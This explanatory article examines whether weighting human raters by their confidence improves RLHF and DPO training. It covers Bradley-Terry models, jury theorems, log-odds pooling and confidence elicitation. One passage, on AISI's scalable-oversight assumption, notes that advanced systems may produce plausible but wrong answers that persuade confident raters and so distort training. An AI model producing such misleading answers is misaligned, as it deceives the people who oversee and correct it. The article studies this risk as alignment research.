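# Weighting human raters by confidence when training AI systems

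## How human ratings train an AI system, and why confidence might matter

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on human judgements. A human rater reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. Training on thousands of these judgements makes the system more likely to produce responses that people prefer. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its standard form counts every judgement equally, whether the rater was certain or close to guessing. Confidence weighting is a proposal to count each judgement in proportion to how confident the rater is, or to how well the rater's confidence has matched the results in the past.

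RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as one part of post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. The other parts are training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics. RLHF mainly handles qualities that are hard to write as rules, such as tone and style. Developers also use AI models as raters, and Lambert writes in the September 2026 edition that the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is unknown.

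### From a comparison to a trained system

The process begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model produces two responses to each request, and a rater compares them. Raters often also report their preference strength, which is how much better they find one response. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and some early work used eight points. Preference strength differs from confidence, which is how sure the rater is. For example, a rater can be certain that one summary is slightly tidier than another, or know that one of two proofs contains a fatal error but have little idea which.

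Raters cannot score every response that a system produces during training, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the raters' choices. It takes a request and a response and returns a single number, the reward r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

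Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 in favour of A gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every reward would not change the probabilities.

Developers train the reward model to minimize the average loss over all pairs in the data, where the loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. It shrinks as the lead grows but never reaches zero, so every label pushes the model to raise the chosen response's reward further relative to the rejected one's.

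In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts far from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from. The raters' mistakes can reach the finished system through the reward model.

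Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular alternative that leaves out the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same goal, high reward with a penalty for drift, and shows that any reward function determines the best language model for it. The paper then solves for the reward in terms of that model. The reward of a response equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the request, where π is the probability that the trained model gives the response, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels, leaving a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model, pair by pair. DPO takes the same kind of label as the reward model does.

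In both methods, a label changes the model little if the model already ranks the pair as the rater did, and corrects it strongly if the model ranks the pair the other way. This is desirable when the label is correct, but when labels are mistaken, the strongest corrections fall on pairs the model had ranked correctly.

### What a single label leaves out

Suppose five raters compare responses A and B, and prefer A by 3 to 2 in one case and 5 to 0 in another. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to criticise the common practice of training on the majority choice. Both votes yield the label "A is better", and training then widens the gap between A and B with equal force in both cases.

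If the five votes in the split case entered the loss separately, the loss would be lowest at a predicted probability of 0.6, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4. A single majority label discards this information, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. That is defensible for the unanimous vote, since all five raters agreed, but with the split vote the model learns to be more certain than the raters were as a group.

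Raters often disagree about which of two responses is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgements behind two public datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters each). After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, the researchers found disagreement in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. They then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on majority labels and tested whether a small reward gap indicated serious disagreement between raters. The models scored 0.458 and 0.482 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

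Entering every vote separately did not help, with scores of 0.438 and 0.489. The models became more cautious in general, including on pairs where the raters agreed. Zhang and colleagues got better scores, 0.615 and 0.582, with a different kind of reward model, which predicts a range of rewards for each response. They trained it to reproduce the whole spread of answers, including whether a preference was slight or significant. It picked the preferred response about as often as the standard models did. These figures are modest and come from fairly small models, but they suggest that the individual answers contain usable information about disagreement that the standard fit discards.

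A developer cannot tell from the majority label or the vote count how confident the raters were. Five raters who each lean slightly towards A produce the same 5-to-0 result as five who are certain. In a 3-to-2 split, the three may have been close to guessing while the two knew the subject well. The usual rule for combining independent votes weights each vote by the log-odds that it is correct, so the two could outweigh the three.

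Earlier versions of the method kept slightly more information about each judgement. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), raters compared short clips of a system's behaviour and could call two clips equally good, in which case the training target gave each a probability of one half. The paper also assumed that raters had a fixed chance of making a mistake, however obvious the comparison. Later work with language models moved towards recording only which response was chosen and which was rejected, a step that Lambert, Gilbert and Zick call binarisation in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023). They also question whether training should use all the data uniformly, given that reward models and people agree only about 60 to 75% of the time. Exceptions to binarisation include a variant of the loss that accounts for the margin between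 the two responses, but the margin records how strongly a rater prefers one response, not how confident the rater is.

### The Alignment Project's question

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) poses confidence weighting as an open research question in *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda for the Alignment Project. The project is an international fund for research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people want) and on keeping such systems under control. It was worth over £15 million when it published the agenda. AISI starts from the premise that weighting responses by confidence gives "higher-precision aggregate estimates", and wants to find out whether alignment improves when developers apply such weights to a training signal.

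The weighting could take several forms. Within-rater weighting compares a rater only with herself, so a choice she was sure about counts for more than one she was hesitant about. This only requires an extra question on the rating form. Between-rater weighting compares people, and AISI suggests giving less weight to raters who are poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is a bad guide to how often they are right. The developer would need a record of each rater's past judgements and some way of knowing which were correct. Finally, a developer could pool several raters' judgements on the same pair, weight each judgement by its confidence, and train on the result. Pooling is the most expensive option per pair because it requires several raters instead of one.

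AISI credits the early thinking behind these questions to Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that if people answered questions about their values reliably, the only remaining uncertainty would be in the machine learning. But people answer unreliably because they have biases and lack specialist knowledge, and because some questions demand more thought than anyone can give them. Irving and Askell were mainly concerned with debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human rater decides which gave the most true and useful information. They expected debate to make good raters better and poor raters worse, so they called for experiments on the raters themselves.

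Several of their questions lead directly to the weighting proposal. They asked whether researchers can tell good raters from bad, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether teams do better than individuals. Research on forecasting gave them some hope, because certain amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. They were more cautious about teams, noting that a majority vote improves judgements that are slightly better than chance but worsens those that are slightly worse than chance. They also thought alignment might require thousands or tens of thousands of people, and that developers might need to find out who judges best and give those people "more weight".

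That last suggestion is between-rater weighting, but based on demonstrated skill rather than confidence. In one of their informal trial debates, Irving and Askell asked raters how confident they were before and after reading the transcript. They did not propose giving more weight to surer answers, so AISI's question goes further. They also identified a problem that AISI faces too. A test for good raters is most useful on questions whose answers nobody knows, but researchers can only check whether the test works on questions with known answers. They advised starting with questions whose answers the experimenters can verify.

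AISI attaches two assumptions to its question, and both affect how useful an answer would be. The first is that outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can know it at the time of rating. For instance, advice may turn out to have good or bad consequences. Without this assumption, a rater cannot be right or wrong, and a statement such as "I am 70% sure" has no clear meaning. The assumption is doubtful for some of the data that developers collect. Zhang and colleagues judged that factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request influenced over 75% of the disagreements they studied. Where raters differ in taste or values, a more confident rater is not necessarily more correct.

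The second assumption is that the model knows more about the task than its raters do. AISI's example is a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it is a general problem that researchers call scalable oversight. Confidence could help here, because a rater who knows she is unsure can say so, and training can then give her rating less weight. But Irving and Askell warned that advanced systems may give answers that sound plausible and are wrong in ways that are hard to spot. A rater convinced by such an answer will be confident and wrong, and weighting by confidence would give her mistake more influence.

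### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A rater's confidence is the probability she gives to her own judgement being correct. In a choice between two responses, it should run from 0.5, a guess, to 1, since anyone below 0.5 ought to switch to the other response. Whether the weights help depends on the calibration and discrimination of a rater's reports, two properties that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely her stated confidence matches the actual share of her judgements that are correct. A well-calibrated rater who says "80%" is right about 80% of the times she says it. Discrimination is how well her confidence separates her correct judgements from her wrong ones.

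A rater who judges 100 pairs, reports 70% confidence every time, and is right on 70 of them is perfectly calibrated. But her confidence ratings show no discrimination, because they are the same for her correct answers and her mistakes. Within-rater weighting would therefore give all 100 judgements the same weight, leaving the training data unchanged.

A second rater is also right on 70 pairs out of 100. She reports 90% confidence on half of them and gets 45 of those 50 right, and she reports 50% on the other half and gets 25 right. She is as accurate and well calibrated as the first rater, but her reports show which labels are more likely to be correct. A developer who kept only her confident judgements would have 50 labels that are 90% correct instead of 100 that are 70% correct. Whether that improves the training depends on how much harm is done by having fewer examples.

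If the second rater were overconfident, and said 99% and 75% where she should have said 90% and 50%, her calibration would be poor but her discrimination would be unchanged. A developer who knew her record could convert her numbers back to the correct ones. This wouldn't help with the first rater, who gave the same number every time. Yet a rule that gave less weight to poorly calibrated raters would favour the first rater over the second if it were applied to their raw reports.

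## Combining votes of unequal reliability

When several raters judge the same answer, a developer has to turn their votes into one label. The mathematics for doing this comes from the study of juries and committees, and starts with a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and each member independently picks the correct one with probability p. In a group of three, the majority is correct if all three members are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). With p = 0.6, a group of three is right 64.8% of the time, a group of seven 71%, and a group of 101 about 98%. According to the theorem, accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows, as long as p is above one half. If p is below one half, accuracy falls towards zero, which is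 why Irving and Askell were cautious about teams of raters.

*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) lists the assumptions of the Condorcet jury theorem. Members vote independently, each has the same probability p of being correct, and a simple majority decides. There are exactly two options, only one of which is correct, and each is equally likely to be correct before the vote. Equal ability is the easiest assumption to relax, because the majority in a very large group is still almost certain to be correct if the average p exceeds one half.

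In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups are more reliable, but they say the conclusion that huge groups are infallible comes from unjustified premises. They see a tension between assuming that votes are independent and assuming that each voter is competent, meaning right more than half the time. For example, a persuasive wrong answer may mislead most of the raters who see it. The raters are then not competent on that answer, and because their mistakes tend to coincide, their votes are not independent when all answers are considered together.

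### Why the weights are log-odds

Majority voting wastes information when some raters are better than others. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the example of five people who vote independently, two of them right 90% of the time and three right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either strong voter alone, because the three weaker voters can outvote the stronger two. The best rule follows the stronger two when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they disagree. It is right 92.7% of the time, so the weaker votes still help if they carry less weight.

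The right weights follow from Bayes' theorem, which describes how evidence should change a probability. The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4, and odds of 1 mean that true and false are equally likely.

Suppose an answer is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone judges it, so the odds that it is right start at 1. A rater who is correct with probability p then votes "right". She votes this way with probability p if the answer is right and 1 − p if it is wrong, so by Bayes' theorem her vote multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p). A vote of "wrong" would divide the odds by the same number. Each later rater who votes independently multiplies or divides the odds by her own ratio.

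Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each vote for "right" adds the rater's log-odds weight to a running total, and each vote for "wrong" subtracts it:

w = log(p/(1 − p))

The group should choose "right" if the total S is above zero. The total also gives the group's confidence, because the probability that the answer is "right" equals 1/(1 + e^−S). This is the same sigmoid function that links rewards to choices in the Bradley-Terry formula.

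| Probability that the vote is correct | Odds | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

A vote cast by guessing gets no weight. A vote that is 90% reliable outweighs five opposing votes that are each 60% reliable, but not six. A rater who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so her vote counts as evidence for the option she rejected.

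Nitzan and Paroush (*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, 1982) and Shapley and Grofman independently discovered the rule as a method for group decisions. Shapley and Grofman acknowledge that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already knew the mathematics. Grofman and colleagues say the rule in effect restates Bayes' theorem.

A rater's weight depends only on her own p, so a developer can calculate it once and use it in any group. Her influence on the outcome also depends on the other raters. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The third person's odds of being right are 2.33, higher than the combined odds of the other two (1.22 × 1.5 = 1.83), so the best rule is to let her decide every time. If the first person improves from 55% to 65%, the first two have combined odds of 2.79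 and can outvote the third, so the best rule becomes a simple majority.

The derivation extends to cases where the two options are not equally likely at first. If nine answers in ten are right, the odds that an answer is right start at 9 to 1, which counts as much as one vote from a 90% reliable rater. The derivation assumes that a rater is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, but a lenient rater is not. If she approves 95% of right answers but also half of the wrong ones, her approval multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, while her rejection divides them by 0.5/0.05 = 10. Her approvals and rejections therefore need separate weights. A rater who tends to prefer whichever response she reads first also needs two weights, one for her votes for the first response and one for her votes for the second.

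### A weight for each rater or for each judgement

The p in the formula can describe a person or a single judgement. In the original theorem it is a person's long-run accuracy, so each rater has a fixed weight, which is called between-rater weighting. A developer could instead use the confidence a rater reports for each judgement. Her weight would then change from one judgement to the next, so weights would vary both within and between raters.

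Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, calculated how much accuracy a group can gain by weighting each vote by the rater's confidence in that judgement. With fixed, equal weights, three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time are right 78.4% of the time as a group. With perfectly calibrated confidence on every judgement, the group's accuracy depends on how much that confidence varies. It is 82% if the raters' uncertainty comes from normally distributed noise, and 89.2% in the best possible case.

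In the best case, each of the three raters knows the answer 40% of the time, guesses the other 60%, and reports which she is doing. The group can only go wrong when all three are guessing, which happens 21.6% of the time (0.6³). It is still right in half of those cases, so it is right 89.2% of the time overall. The gain is smaller when the raters' confidence is less extreme. If each rater is 90% sure on a third of the pairs and 60% sure on the rest, she is again right 70% of the time overall, but three such raters would be right 83.2% of the time by the same method.

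Individual accuracy is the same in all these groups, so the gain comes entirely from the raters' discrimination. These figures are calculated for ideal raters, not measured from people. Meyen and colleagues warn that an unweighted majority can do better than a weighted one if reported confidence is badly biased.

### Adding log-odds or averaging probabilities

Suppose three raters check an answer. Rater A is 90% sure that it is wrong, while B and C are each 60% sure that it is right. Under majority vote, the answer counts as right. Under the log-odds rule, A's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is wrong, and the votes of B and C each divide those odds by 1.5. The final odds are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that the answer is wrong.

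A developer might instead average the three probabilities, a method called linear pooling. Rater A gives a 90% chance that the answer is wrong, and B and C each give 40%. The average is 57%, so this method also reverses the majority's verdict, but with much less confidence.

Adding log-odds treats each report as separate evidence, whereas averaging treats the reports as alternative estimates of one number. The difference is clearest when raters agree. If three raters are each 70% sure that a piece of code works, the average is 70%, but adding their log-odds gives 93%. The higher figure makes sense if one rater ran the code, another checked it against the documentation, and the third had seen whether a similar program worked, because each then has a separate reason for her judgment. If all three only read the same explanation and found it 70% convincing, they share one piece of evidence, and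 70% is the better figure.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, make a similar distinction. They compare linear pooling with multiplicative pooling, which in this example is the same as adding log-odds, and with geometric pooling, which averages the log-odds. Multiplicative pooling suits people who each have private information, and geometric pooling suits people who share the same information. In the three-rater example, geometric pooling puts the probability that the answer is wrong at 61%. Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be justified "procedurally", as a fair way to give everyone a say, but not "epistemically", as the best way to find the truth.

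Raters usually fall somewhere between these cases, because they read the same response but bring different knowledge to it. They also tend to share a rough idea of how often the system is right. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and three raters who can't judge a particular answer each report 80%. Adding their log-odds gives 98%, although none of them has learned anything about the answer. A developer can avoid this by subtracting the base rate's log-odds from each rater's log-odds, adding up the differences, and then adding the base rate's log-odds back once. Here each difference is zero, so the result is 80%.

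Averaging limits the damage that one rater can do. If A had said 99.9% instead of 90%, the log-odds rule would have put the probability of a wrong answer at 99.8%, while the average would have risen only from 57% to 60%. That rise is too small if A really is right 999 times in 1,000, but it is a useful protection if she is merely overconfident. Under the log-odds rule, a report of 100% would have infinite weight. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) adopts the convention that a completely certain person decides the vote, and that two such people cancel out if they disagree. A cautious developer could instead cap reports at, for example, 95%, so that no vote could weigh more than 2.94.

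Adding log-odds is therefore the better choice for factual questions when raters have separate evidence and a developer has checked their calibration. Some form of averaging is safer when raters mostly share their evidence, or when nobody knows how far to trust their numbers. A developer who trains on each report separately instead of pooling them is also averaging, perhaps unintentionally. If the three raters' probabilities enter the training loss as separate soft labels, the loss is lowest at their mean of 57%, just as separate votes in a 3-to-2 split led to a prediction of 0.6.

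### Weighting numerical ratings

Raters sometimes score a response on a scale, such as 0 to 10, instead of voting. The corresponding rule weights each score in proportion to 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the rater's errors. If her scores are not systematically too high or too low, this variance is the average of her squared errors.

Two raters are enough to derive it. Suppose their errors are independent, with variances σ₁² and σ₂². If the first score gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined score is

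V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂², so the two weights are in the ratio 1/σ₁² to 1/σ₂². For any number of independent raters, each rater's weight is proportional to 1/σ², which statisticians call the precision of a measurement. The precisions add up, much as log-odds do for votes, and the variance of the best combination is 1 divided by their sum.

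Suppose rater A is typically off by 1 point and raters B and C by 2 points, so the variances are 1, 4 and 4. A plain average of the three scores has a variance of (1 + 4 + 4)/9 = 1, which is no better than A's score alone. Inverse-variance weighting gives A two thirds of the weight and B and C one sixth each. This reduces the variance to 0.67 and the typical error to 0.82 points. A developer would need six raters like B to do as well with a plain average. If A scores a response 8 while B and C score it 5, the plain average is 6 and the weighted average is 7.

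The gain is much smaller when raters are similarly reliable. With two raters whose variances are 1 and 1.5, a plain average has a variance of 0.625, and the best weights only reduce it to 0.6. The weights also don't correct for a rater who always scores two points too high, so a developer has to measure that bias and subtract it first.

### When equal weights do better

These calculations assume that the developer knows each rater's reliability. In practice the developer has to estimate it, for example from gold questions, and the estimate has errors. An estimated weight can easily be further from the best weight than an equal weight would be.

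If two raters are equally good, each with an error variance of 1, a plain average is the best combination and has a variance of 0.5. Suppose a developer does not know that they are equally good, and calculates inverse-variance weights from their errors on five gold questions. One rater will look better than the other by chance. If the errors are normally distributed, the resulting weights raise the expected variance to 0.58, which is 17% higher than with a plain average. With 50 gold questions, the increase is only about 2%.

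Estimated weights improve on equal weights only if the expected squared error in the weight is smaller than the squared distance between the best weight and one half. For the raters with variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weight is 0.6, only 0.1 from one half. The developer would need roughly two dozen gold questions per rater just to match equal weights, and even knowing the best weight exactly would reduce the variance by only 4%. When the variances are 1 and 4, the best weight is 0.8, and a few gold questions per rater are enough.

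In theory, the best way to combine forecasts of growth or inflation takes account of each forecaster's record. In practice, a plain average often does as well or better, and economists have seen this so often that they call it the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that records are too short to estimate the weights accurately. The problem grows with the number of forecasters. If their errors are correlated, the best weights depend on every pair of forecasters, so weighting twenty forecasters means estimating 20 variances and 190 covariances.

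Log-odds weights are especially sensitive to short records, because they rise without limit as p approaches 1. A rater who is right 70% of the time has about a 3% chance of answering ten gold questions correctly in a row. Among 100 such raters, a developer would expect about three perfect scores, and using those scores as p would give each of the three raters infinite weight. One remedy is to move each estimated weight towards the average, and further when the rater's record is short.

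If the developer only needs to know which option wins, rough weights are often good enough. In Shapley and Grofman's group of five, the decisions are the same whether the two stronger members each have 26% or 47% of the total weight, and the group is right 92.7% of the time either way. Grofman and colleagues add, from work they had not yet published, that the best weights seem to improve little on a simple majority in large groups.

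This protection is weaker in AI training, because public preference datasets such as MultiPref have only a few raters per pair, so a single weight can change the outcome. A developer who trains on soft labels also needs the probability as well as the winner. In the three-rater example, halving every weight would leave the verdict unchanged but lower the probability that the answer is wrong from 80% to 67%.

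### What the rule requires

The log-odds rule is optimal only if the raters are independent, in the sense that the truth is the only reason their votes agree. Meyen and colleagues give the example of several radiologists who read the same X-ray. A poor image affects all their diagnoses, and in the worst case their opinions together contain no more information than a single opinion. Raters who read the same response can likewise make correlated errors, which make the rule too confident.

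The rule also needs a calibrated p, and a developer may have to correct the raters' reported confidence before calculating any weights.

Finally, there has to be a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems, and it is the first assumption AISI attaches to its question about confidence weighting. Shapley and Grofman exclude cases where people want different things and could not agree even in principle on what makes one option better. But they point out that many apparent disagreements about goals are really about consequences, which a group can judge correctly or incorrectly.

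They also suggest that where no correct answer seems to exist, it can be defined as whatever the majority of an infinitely large population would choose. For a question of tone or style, a developer could define the better response as the one most users would prefer. A rater's p would then be the probability that she agrees with most users, and the log-odds rule would apply as before. But a rater with unusual tastes would get a low or even negative weight, however well she knew her own preferences.

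## Asking raters how sure they are, and correcting the answers

The log-odds rule needs a probability for every judgement. A rater can state one as a number, pick a phrase such as "moderately sure", or reveal it through a bet. Response times indirectly indicate something slightly different. Whatever the method, people's reports contain systematic errors, which a developer can partly correct.

### Ways of asking

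The simplest method is a numerical scale. In their 2021 experiment, Meyen and colleagues had people choose between two options and then mark their confidence from 50% (completely unsure) to 100% (completely sure). Such a scale gives the developer a number to put into the formula, but it can also prompt people to reason formally instead of relying on a feeling.

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, prefer a few verbal confidence levels, because psychologists have found that people are more comfortable giving coarse answers than precise ones. When there are more than two possible answers, a developer can ask about each one. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), 480 raters looked at about 70 images each and answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. This let a rater record that a scrawl was certainly not a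 3 but might be a 1 or a 7.

Verbal confidence levels have to be converted to numbers before they can serve as weights. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) converted confidence ratings from 1 to 5 into probabilities from 0.6 to 1. They tried several conversions and kept the one that produced the best classifier. They then averaged the probabilities, so a value of 1 caused no problem, but it would get infinite weight under the log-odds rule. A developer with gold questions can instead measure how often raters are right at each confidence level. If raters are right on 74% of the gold questions they mark "moderately sure", answers with that label get a log-odds weight of 1.05.

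Betting methods give raters a reason to report their confidence carefully. *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* uses one called matching probability. A participant makes a choice and states a probability p, between 50% and 100%, that it is right. A computer then draws a random number r from the same range. If p is at least r, she wins €5 for a correct choice. Otherwise, she plays a lottery that pays €5 with probability r.

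The rater does best by reporting her true confidence. Suppose she believes she is 70% likely to be right. If she says 90% and the computer draws 80%, she keeps her 70% chance of winning instead of getting an 80% chance. If she says 55% and the computer draws 60%, she swaps her 70% chance for a 60% one. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because she is always comparing two chances of winning the same prize.

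Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, compared matching probability with two other ways of reporting confidence. They showed 113 students pairs of circles for 0.7 seconds and asked which circle contained more dots. One group stated their confidence on a plain scale, another used matching probability, and a third chose from a list of bets that paid different amounts for right and wrong answers. The researchers calculated how confident an ideal observer with each student's eyesight would have been, and the matching-probability reports came closest to those values.

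The other two methods had flaws. Many students using the plain scale left it at 75%, where the marker started, though a developer could easily avoid this by leaving the scale blank until the rater clicks on it. Almost two thirds of the students' choices from the list of bets corresponded to a confidence of exactly 50% or 100%. Matching probability may not do as well in comparisons of chatbot responses, where nobody can calculate the ideal confidence, and someone must know the right answer to settle the bet.

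### Confidence and preference strength

Suppose two responses give the same pancake recipe, but response B has a spelling mistake. A rater is 98% sure that A is better, though only slightly. In the next pair, the responses recommend different doses of a medicine, and one is dangerous. She thinks the dangerous dose is in B, but she is only 60% sure. If she is right, A is far better.

The recipe judgement should have a log-odds weight of 3.89 and the dose judgement 0.41. A developer who treated "slightly better" and "much better" as levels of confidence would give the dose judgement more weight. The rater may also be unsure how to use a preference slider for the medicine. She could move it to the end because the difference matters so much, or leave it near the middle because she has doubts. Asking her how much better A is, and then how likely she is to be right, separates preference strength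 from confidence. The developer can then use preference strength to help decide how large a reward gap the model should learn, as margin losses do, and use confidence to help decide how far to trust the label.

Both questions assume that the rater has a settled judgement to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often form an answer on the spot or understand the same question differently. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. If a rater has no settled view, her stated confidence may reflect only her mood or how she read the question.

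Response time measures preference strength more directly than confidence. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) draws on psychological evidence that people choose faster when they have a stronger preference. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a limit in favour of one option. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the limits at +½ and −½ and lets the evidence drift at a rate equal to the difference in reward, v. The chance of choosing the better response is then sigmoid(v), exactly as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the average time is

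E[T] = tanh(v/2) / (2v)

In the model's units of time, a choice takes 0.25 on average when the rewards are equal, 0.15 when they differ by 3, and 0.10 when they differ by 5. Response times clearly separate gaps of 3 and 5, but choices alone hardly do, because raters pick the better response 95% of the time at a gap of 3 and 99% at a gap of 5. If a choice counts as +½ or −½, the average choice divided by the average time equals the reward gap v, so a developer can recover the gap from the two averages.

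*Preference Learning with Response Time* reports that using response times significantly improved reward learning on image preferences. Text is harder because the time includes reading, so preferences between long responses could look weak. In the pancake example, the rater may need a minute to find the spelling mistake and then be certain. Also, in the simplest version of the model, correct and mistaken choices on the same pair take equally long on average. A slow answer therefore suggests a close comparison but doesn't show whether the rater made a mistake.

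### How reported confidence goes wrong

The students in the dot experiment were overconfident with all three methods. When they reported 100% confidence, they were right 86.9% of the time, and when they reported 50%, they were right 57.8% of the time. A developer who took these reports literally would have given infinite weight to the answers reported at 100% and no weight to those reported at 50%. The students' accuracy justified weights of 1.89 and 0.31. The payments rewarded honesty, but people who overestimate their accuracy can honestly report too much confidence.

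People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Martín-Luengo, Zinchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Russian Norms for 500 General-Knowledge Questions*, found this effect when 103 people answered 500 multiple-choice questions. Meyen and colleagues found a similar pattern among 21 students who judged whether a sequence of coloured disks came from a fair or a biased coin. Where the evidence justified 50% confidence, the students reported about 55%, and each further 10 points of justified confidence raised their reports by only 7.8 points. Part of this may come from the scale, since a person with no idea can only err upwards from 50%.

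Even a rational rater can show this effect. Suppose she is right on 50% of hard pairs and 90% of easy ones, sees equal numbers of each, and can't tell which are which. Her best report is 70% every time. She is calibrated overall, but a researcher who sorts the pairs by difficulty will find her 20 points overconfident on the hard ones and 20 points underconfident on the easy ones. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* gives this explanation and reproduces the effect with a model of an observer who doesn't know how difficult each trial is.

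This matters when a developer chooses gold questions. If they are easier than the ordinary work, raters will look less overconfident than they are, and if they are trick questions, raters will look more overconfident. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* describes a long-standing argument that researchers exaggerated overconfidence by choosing too many tricky questions, and notes that random samples of questions often reduce or remove the overconfidence. Gold questions should therefore be a random sample of the pairs that raters normally see, as far as anyone can establish the right answers.

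Hard questions can also make confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* found this among nurses in a clinical simulation, who were also overconfident on hard judgements and underconfident on easy ones. This is a problem for developers, who would most like to know which labels to trust on difficult pairs.

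People also use the same confidence scale differently. In the Russian study, men and women both answered 61% of the history questions correctly, but men reported 68% confidence on average and women 61%. In a two-way choice, 68% confidence gives a log-odds weight of 0.75 and 61% gives 0.45. Weighting by raw confidence could therefore give one group of raters more influence with no gain in accuracy.

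*Do opinion leaders know more?* surveyed 2,022 people about agriculture and classed 51.7% of them as overconfident and 28.7% as underconfident by more than 5 points. The survey exaggerates how much people differ, because each person judged only nine statements, and someone who is right 70% of the time will often score 15 points above or below that by luck. But *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) also describes significant individual differences in over- and underconfidence, so a single correction is unlikely to suit all raters.

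### How one overconfident rater changes the verdict

In the earlier three-rater example, A's 90% confidence outweighed the 60% confidence of B and C, and the odds were 4 to 1 that the answer was wrong. If A's "90%" judgements are right only 65% of the time, her odds fall from 9 to 0.65/0.35 = 1.86. Dividing by 1.5 for each of the other two votes gives group odds of about 0.83. The probability that the answer is wrong drops from 80% to 45%, so the decision changes from "wrong" to "right".

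A's vote should prevail only if she is right on at least 69% of such judgements. The rule assumes her stated 90% is accurate, so it cannot detect when her true accuracy is below 69%.

Errors in stated confidence matter more near the top of the scale. Moving from 60% to 65% adds 0.21 to a rater's weight, while moving from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 and from 94% to 99% adds 1.84. Raters who are very sure therefore need the most careful checking. Multiplying every weight by the same factor leaves the verdict unchanged, so the main danger is that some raters exaggerate more than others.

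### Scoring reports with the Brier score

To correct or reward reports, a developer needs a way to score them. One option is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the judgement was right and 0 if it was wrong, and lower scores are better. A rater who reports 90% scores 0.01 when she is right and 0.81 when she is wrong.

Suppose she believes that she is right with probability p but reports r. The score she expects is

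p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

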